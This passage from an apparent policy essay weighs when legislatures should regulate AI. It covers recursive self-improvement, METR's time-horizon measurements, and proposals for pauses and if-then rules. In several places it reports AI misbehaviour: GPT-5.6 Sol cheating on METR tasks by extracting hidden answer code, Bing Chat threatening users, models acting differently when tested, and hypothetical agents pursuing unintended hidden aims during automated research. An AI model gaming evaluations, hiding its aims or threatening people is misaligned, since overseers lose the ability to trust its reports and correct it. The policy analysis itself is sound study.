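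Leicht accepts that this last point is a reason not to wait for harm. He opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025, because a government might need to act quickly. He supports transparency rules in the meantime but doesn't think they are enough. He suspects that advocates who warn of the biggest risk in history and then ask for a reporting duty will struggle to recruit politicians who want a solution to campaign on.

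Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that legislators are far more likely to err by acting too soon than too late. A new statute creates compliance departments and business models that depend on it, so it can survive even if it works badly. It can also spread, as California's flammability rule for furniture did when it effectively became a national standard. People only later understood the health harms of the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it.

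If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want each law to expire unless renewed, to take effect only when an agency can enforce it, and to include a review of whether it worked. They doubt that politicians will be patient enough for this, so they would leave most problems to the common law, the principles that judges develop case by case. A court can apply existing ideas about negligence and defective products to a new technology, and litigation brings out facts that no legislature could have anticipated.

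Liability could work well for defamation or a car crash, where an injured person can sue and receive compensation, but it works badly for a catastrophe. Ball made this point himself in the 80,000 Hours interview when he said "I look forward to suing them" to mock the idea of holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic.

### Marginal risk and resilience

Martin Casado (2024) argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing law only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the new kinds of danger it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. He argues that earlier alarms were wrong. People called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but people later used far more powerful models for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. Deepfakes also did not visibly swing the 2024 US election.

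Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would bear some of the cost of regulating them. This doesn't make him wrong, and it is sensible to ask what AI adds to existing dangers. But he counts safer cars and better diagnoses as signs that AI is "tremendously safe", although they are weak evidence about the risk it adds in other uses. His examples also date from 2024, before AI agents had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

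The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of forecasts of any kind. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they wrote of risks from artificial general intelligence, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens, through measures such as better defences, research funding and incident reporting. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, which they think would make society more fragile.

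Slow adoption by ordinary businesses offers little protection against an attacker who adopts AI quickly, or against a model that causes trouble before its release. Still, resilience is useful under many forecasts. It also requires governments to do quite a lot now, so it supports delaying only restrictions.

### When a high bar keeps the evidence away

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that a government that demands too much of it before acting may never get it, because companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it.

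The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Researchers can spot a model that insults a group of people more easily than one with a subtler bias. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount warnings. Industry money also distorts the evidence, since AI companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI. Casper and colleagues report that a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

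Casper and colleagues see a precedent in tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both remarks beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 and ask readers to tell them apart. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

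Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about it, as nutrition labeling rules do for food companies. Casper and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

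They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their frontier systems, including those used only internally. Developers would also have to document:

- each system's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale
- their own risk assessments
- risk assessments by independent outsiders
- their plans for reducing risks to society
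- how people use the system after deployment, and with what effects
- their security measures
- their computing resources
- their procedures for shutting a system down

Authorities would receive these documents in full, and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, which would give companies a reason to keep up with the industry's best practice. The last three goals are labeling AI-generated content, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents promptly.

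Casper and colleagues then checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. The table shows how many of the 15 goals each had met.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed only, in full or part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
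| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

No jurisdiction let courts compare companies' documents in the way proposed. The United States, Britain and Canada earned all their points for having an AI institute. The scores describe rules on paper, so the EU's high score doesn't show that its rules have produced useful evidence.

The American row is now out of date at state level. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 makes developers set up confidential channels for employees with safety concerns, in addition to its reporting duties. But according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. The state may therefore never learn of a near miss in one of those categories, which is the problem Casper and colleagues describe.

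### What a defender of waiting can answer

Much of this reply does not answer Ball and Leicht, because both already support transparency rules. They could accept most of the 15 goals and still insist on waiting before governments set technical standards or forbid a model's release. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball also argued that developers earn back their spending in the few months before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay" costs them money. He published this shortly after announcing his move to OpenAI, but the cost could still be real. Rules that delay releases would impose much more of it than a duty to file a report.

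The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because many claims about catastrophic AI risk concern systems that don't yet exist. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already published a report linking smoking to lung cancer, so the doctor who asked Congress for more evidence was resisting a substantial body of it. People who are honestly uncertain often use the same words as people who are stalling, so we can't tell them apart by comparing quotations. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the early warnings proved right. Dickinson and Frazier would point to the lift, which inspired a great deal of regulation and case law despite many successful demonstrations.

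Defenders of waiting can also dispute that process rules cost little. Casper and colleagues call the downside of extra paperwork practically negligible, but Dickinson and Frazier cite American environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each. The Government Accountability Office has found little information on whether that process is worth it. Dickinson and Frazier also argue that a developer's report creates only the appearance of oversight if nobody in government can evaluate it.

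This is why they want reporting duties to start only once an agency has the necessary expertise. But an agency gains that expertise partly by handling reports, as Hadfield expects California's office to do. A legislature could instead require reports from only the few largest developers at first, fund the staff to read them, and extend the duty later.

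## The case that some risks arrive too fast for reactive policy

A legislature that starts by requiring a few reports and expands the requirement later is counting on being able to correct its mistakes. Some people accept this approach for most AI risks but not for the worst ones, because the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it.

### Bostrom's argument

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He pointed out that people learned to manage most other dangers by trial and error. Car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal killed many people, but the survivors could study what happened and change their behaviour. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from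 errors." He concluded that governments have to anticipate such risks and accept the moral and economic burdens of acting before anything goes wrong.

Some precautions will guard against dangers that turn out not to exist. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people building the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because people can only act on their best current estimate.

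His argument is hard to dispute for a catastrophe that kills everyone without warning, but it doesn't show that any particular AI risk is like that. A terrible disaster can leave plenty of people to learn from it, and smaller failures of the same kind may come before one that kills everyone.

### When people can learn from mistakes

Trial and error works well when people can see the harm, when even a bad case leaves society able to function, when someone can reverse the damage or at least compensate the victims, and when the government can correct its rules faster than the harm grows. Bostrom's existential risks violate the second and third conditions by definition, but lesser harms can violate some of them too. For example, a company can't recover model weights that a thief has already copied.

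Consumer fraud that uses AI, such as a cloned voice asking a grandparent for money, mostly meets the conditions. Victims usually notice the loss, each loss is limited, and a bank can sometimes return the money. Congress has been slow here as well. The law firm Steptoe (2026) included an Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act in its February tracker of federal bills. In August, Steptoe still listed a separate bill on fraudulent online advertising as "Introduced". People lose money during the delay, but Congress can still pass a good law next year.

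Loss of control during automated AI research might meet none of the four conditions. Suppose a company lets AI agents write and test most of the code for its next model, and the agents pursue an aim nobody intended. Outsiders couldn't see this, and the staff might miss it too, since models can behave differently when they detect a test. If the agents gained access to other companies' computers, the damage would spread beyond the developer. Reversing the damage would mean finding and stopping every copy of the agents.

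None of this is certain. Monitoring might catch the agents early, and people might regain control after a first failure. Whether a legislature could respond in time depends heavily on the fourth condition.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the process in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its current model, the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. Each round leaves the staff less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build another.

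Such a loop can level off. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in a company's models speeds up research enough to yield another 5 percent, which yields another 2.5 percent, and so on. The extra gains shrink, and the total approaches 20 percent. If each improvement led to a slightly larger one instead, progress would keep accelerating until some other input ran short.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he previously thought. The second is less clear, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and extra labour may achieve little without enough of it. Davidson therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he once did, but he thinks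 an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable.

Warning time could shrink even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a danger first becomes visible when models are three years from causing serious harm at the old pace of progress. The government then has about 26 months if progress is 1.4 times as fast, 18 months if it is twice as fast, and 12 months if it is three times as fast. A legislature that took about 19 months, as California's did, would act in time only in the first case.

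These figures assume that the pace stays constant once it has risen. But some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models.

### How fast AI is improving

METR also produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time a task takes a human expert predicts a model's success well.

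Before 2024, the horizon grew about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. By early 2026, it was growing closer to tenfold a year, doubling every three to four months. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons for an 80 percent success rate rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

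The latest horizon estimates are unreliable because METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and it has had too few of them. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

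Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts that we can learn much from the measure. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can score, they don't involve working with anyone else, and mistakes matter in few of them. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way. METR had acknowledged the limitations of its tasks in its original paper.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse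 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This matters for recursive self-improvement because AI research needs both kinds of skill. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but developers find it harder to train models on tasks a computer can't easily check, such as judging whether a new line of research is worth a year of work.

### What happens inside the companies

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably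 explains most of the acceleration.

METR based this partly on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also interviewed about 15 staff members, who said that AI was mainly assisting people and had done little fully autonomous research so far. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

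Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the central claim.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to give a one-off jump in ability. He estimates that without this jump, Anthropic's progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR would reply to Ord that the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously, but outsiders can't weigh that evidence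 against his.

The study also shows how late the public can learn about a change of this kind. In August, Anthropic reported that its models did not yet make two years of progress possible in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, about 16 weeks after that date. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed its line. A legislature that waited for a visible sign before acting would have started months late.

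In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it estimates a rise from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent when writing code for running models. OpenAI still regards people as central to the work.

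Using OpenAI's data, Naam estimates that OpenAI's models can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at an 80 percent success rate, and Google's can handle tasks of about nine minutes. Forecasts based on METR's chart give figures more than 30 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models can handle at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

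The 16 minutes and the 46 percent are compatible because one measure requires far more reliability than the other. Which one matters depends on how a company uses its agents. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if the failures are easy to spot. Agents left unsupervised would need to be much more reliable, so OpenAI's data are consistent with AI speeding up research for some time before it replaces the researchers.

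Another METR experiment tested whether agents could do useful research more cheaply than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and every model became less cost-effective than human labour by the time its spending reached $3,300. Newer models may do better, but in this test the agents stopped finding inexpensive improvements early.

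Forecasters disagree even more widely. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, called METR's findings at Anthropic a big update towards superintelligence within one or two years, according to Rodriguez. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), published much later dates. Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

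Those dates predate METR's study. They also refer to a demanding target, a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate most AI research long before it met that standard. Someone who accepts the institute's dates could therefore still worry about having too little warning, although slow progress in other fields would make a sudden takeover of the economy less likely.

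The combined evidence supports a real acceleration in which AI plays a part, but it doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself. The acceleration could be anywhere from a factor of roughly 1.3, which by the earlier arithmetic would give 28 months of warning, to a factor of 3, which would give 12.

### What supporters ask of legislatures

People who hold this view agree that governments should act before a catastrophe, but their proposals differ. The mildest is to slow the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own.

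WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

Amodei and his competitors would find it hard to slow down alone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, collects several of their earlier statements. Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. A law could bind all American companies at once, but not companies in China.

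Rob Wiblin, another host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to slow the race while models are around human level. He thinks developers need that time to test how their models behave, check the models' work, and improve the techniques for giving them the right aims. Without the delay, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that hide aims their developers never intended.

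Proposals for a full pause go further. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI companies to stop for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The companies did not stop. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt new data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards. Irreplaceable's campaign aims to halt frontier development.

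The most restrictive proposal combines a pause with a permanent ban. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September, and it became two companion bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two kinds of system that nobody could develop or deploy:

- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
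- a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government

The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal regulator was operating and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Al Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

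When Sanders and Casar announced the plan, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the level of support for it was unclear. Both bills were still in committee after the November elections, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", the Associated Press reported, but that doesn't mean they support this ban.

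The next Congress may be more sympathetic, but Trump could veto a strong bill. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if they all voted together. Wiblin doubts that enough Republicans would vote for strict rules without another alarming incident. If he's right, Congress would still be reacting to events.

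### Writing rules for systems nobody has built

The main objection is that a legislature that regulates an unseen system may target the wrong thing. Bostrom's own paper listed possible causes of human extinction roughly in order of how likely he thought them, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. A legislature that had followed this order in 2002 would have started with microscopic self-replicating robots, which nobody has built.

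The proposed ban has a similar problem with its definition. Current models beat most people on many tests but fail at other tasks, such as designing a useful evaluation. Before sentencing anyone to prison, a court would have to decide which domains count and how many make a "broad range". Landes lists writing a legally defensible definition among the bill's main obstacles. The bill's compute threshold may also miss important advances, since METR did not attribute Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in training compute.

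Supporters of a pause can reply that they don't need to know what a dangerous system will look like. Extra time to test models and check their work would be useful whichever technical approach succeeds. If Congress paused too much, it could lift the pause and the country would have lost some months of progress, but it might have no way to undo a loss of control.

This is a much better defence of a pause than of a permanent ban, which needs a definition. The defence also assumes that the pause would end. The Sanders–Casar pause would end only when the regulator was ready, so a slow or underfunded agency could prolong it for years. Landes adds that unless there is an international agreement, the United States might give up its lead without making anyone safer. Researchers could use the time to study existing models, but they would learn little about the next generation.

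OpenAI has suggested a less drastic law that would require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, such as how much of their research AI does unaided. This would not slow anyone down, but it depends less on guesses about future systems and would give legislators a better idea of how much warning they are likely to get. Regulators would also need the right to see what companies leave out. Anthropic, for example, withheld most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions for commercial reasons.

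## The case for preparing powers in advance

Tracking the signs of recursive self-improvement would inform legislators without restricting any company. Some researchers would build a whole strategy on such measures, in which the government gathers information, hires experts and acquires legal powers now, but restricts AI only if that becomes necessary.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for this strategy. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their essay starts from four assumptions:

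- There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years.

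In a preview version of the essay's website, Winter and Bullock list a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will outweigh its risks. The argument in the dated essay is stronger because it doesn't need this assumption. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can also want a competent government.

The case for preparing in advance depends most on the assumption that institutions are slow to build. If an agency could hire experts and set up secure channels within weeks, it could safely wait for the danger to appear. Winter and Bullock point out that governments already struggle to fill AI posts, since private companies can pay many times more and American hiring procedures are slow. This makes long delays plausible, though Winter and Bullock don't estimate how many years the work would take.

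The proposal is "radical" in how much money and political effort its proponents want governments to put into preparation. They think the amount should be almost unlimited, because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify it. This argument is more convincing for money than for political effort. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a measure that probably won't help could displace one that would.

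### What the measures would cost companies

Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, which is more plausible for some of the measures than for others.

The power to require reports is probably the least burdensome. Under Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Winter and Bullock describe the total burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. Most of the work is in running the tests, writing up the results and checking them for trade secrets, but large developers already did much of this voluntarily. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency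 of the reports.

Protecting whistleblowers should also have few drawbacks. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock support Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. They concede that companies might face some frivolous lawsuits, and that badly drafted protections could help employees take trade secrets.

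They also want the government to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the United States. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost unless the tests were compulsory and held up releases, in which case developers would face the cost of delay that Ball describes. Winter and Bullock also want independent auditors to check companies' safety policies, though they admit audits are more burdensome than reports.

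Securing model weights is the measure least likely to be cheap. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts. According to Anthropic's post on its safety policy (2026), the research organisation RAND called the level of security needed to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. A standard that companies can meet cheaply is therefore unlikely to stop those attackers.

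Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark endorses all of the essay's recommendations in *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) and agrees that the burden of the measures would be small compared with their benefits. His company already publishes many of the documents that such laws require, so his view is weak evidence of the burden on a competitor that doesn't. The claim that the burdens are negligible is credible for reporting and whistleblowing, doubtful for compulsory testing, and wrong for the strongest security measures.

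### The parts of an if-then rule

A well-informed government still needs a way to act on what it knows. One option is an if-then rule, a duty or power that takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

AI companies tried these rules first. In early 2024, for example, Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities it would test for, including the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. If a model came close, the company might need stronger safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a Carnegie Endowment article, compares such commitments to the first version of a software product. A company publishes a rough policy, finds its flaws, and revises it. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, thinks a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so a company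 that waited for one would have no policy in the meantime.

Karnofsky expected governments to find this harder than companies do, because every change to a law starts a new political fight. Powers are also hard to take back once an agency has them. He suggested creating agencies with money and expert staff but limited powers, which legislators could extend if the agencies earned their trust.

Anyone drafting an if-then rule has to decide what the condition is, who measures it, who decides whether it has been met, what happens next and who can appeal. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes one already in law, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act. The table compares Article 51 with the voluntary policy Anthropic followed until February 2026.

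| | EU AI Act | Anthropic's earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | The model crosses a capability threshold, such as helping people make biological weapons |
| Who measures | The developer estimates its compute; evaluations can also show the capabilities | Anthropic |
| Who decides | The European Commission can designate a model | Anthropic |
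| What follows | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Anthropic must add stricter safeguards, or pause until it can |
| Who can appeal | The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider | Nobody outside the company |

A developer can appeal to correct a false alarm, but it is unlikely to tell regulators that they have overlooked its dangerous model, so someone else needs a way to do that. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has missed.

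### Choosing a condition that lasts

Training compute is the usual condition, but it is becoming a worse guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, illustrate this with SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered, even though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

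Compute is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or count the same work twice when a training run fails and restarts. It is also unclear whether the law should cover a small model that uses a more efficient design invented by a covered model. Regulators could answer these questions, but they would have to keep revising their answers, and two states might disagree.

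SB 1047 also had a training-cost threshold of $100 million. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model, and Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to update the threshold. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency define a frontier model and keep the definition up to date. But they think legislators probably added the fixed amount to reassure startups that the law wouldn't reach them, and a definition that an agency can change gives less reassurance.

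Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws to apply to companies rather than to specific dangerous capabilities, because if testing a model could bring a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to test it. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect this group of companies to change more slowly than the technology.

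They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's mistake can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later. AI developers also create risks that no single model's properties reveal. For example, a company might fail to protect a secret training method, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows about biological threats. A law that regulates companies rather than individual models could cover such activities, including the internal use that Kwon and Casper worry about.

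A spending threshold could still miss a developer that achieved a lot with little money. It also does not show when a company's models have become dangerous enough to need stricter rules. A legislature could use spending to decide which companies must test and report, and use a specified capability to decide when stricter duties begin. A company could then no longer escape the law by not testing, though it might still test badly.

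### When nobody can read the measurement

A rule that depends on a model's capability needs a usable measurement of that capability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

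METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours at a 50 percent success rate. Counting cheating as success raised the figure above 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. One reason is that only five of the 228 tasks in its test suite would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

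Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two methods. Choosing the method in advance would leave less to argue about, but it wouldn't settle whether the law covered the model, because the range around the usual method's estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours.

METR still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend in AI progress. This was a reasonable expert judgment, but OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.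 A legal rule would need an evaluator whose conclusions the developer can't block from publication.

The rule also needs a default for unclear results. Anthropic's quick tests couldn't show whether the risk of its models helping with biological weapons was low or high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway. A statute could require the same whenever a developer can't show that its model is below the threshold, though some companies would then pay for safeguards they didn't need.

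### When the company controls the promise

A company can also change a voluntary rule when keeping it becomes inconvenient. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that general commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying highly capable models in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end this delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

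Anthropic said it made the change because capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and one company couldn't achieve the highest levels of security alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

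A statute could solve part of this problem. It would bind a company's domestic competitors too, and the company couldn't repeal it when competition increased. But it wouldn't make the thresholds clearer or bind developers abroad.

Anthropic says its earlier policy did push staff to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. Those filters came into use in May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits company frameworks like this one with laying a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

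Anthropic introduced the filters while it was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and it says the cost to the company was reasonable. It tightened security at the same time, and trusted users can get exemptions from the filters.

A company can act on an if-then rule before the evidence is conclusive, and the consequence can be extra safeguards rather than a ban. But Anthropic wrote the condition, judged its own models against it and chose the consequence, so it was also free to rewrite its policy in 2026.

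### Getting the powers and limiting their misuse

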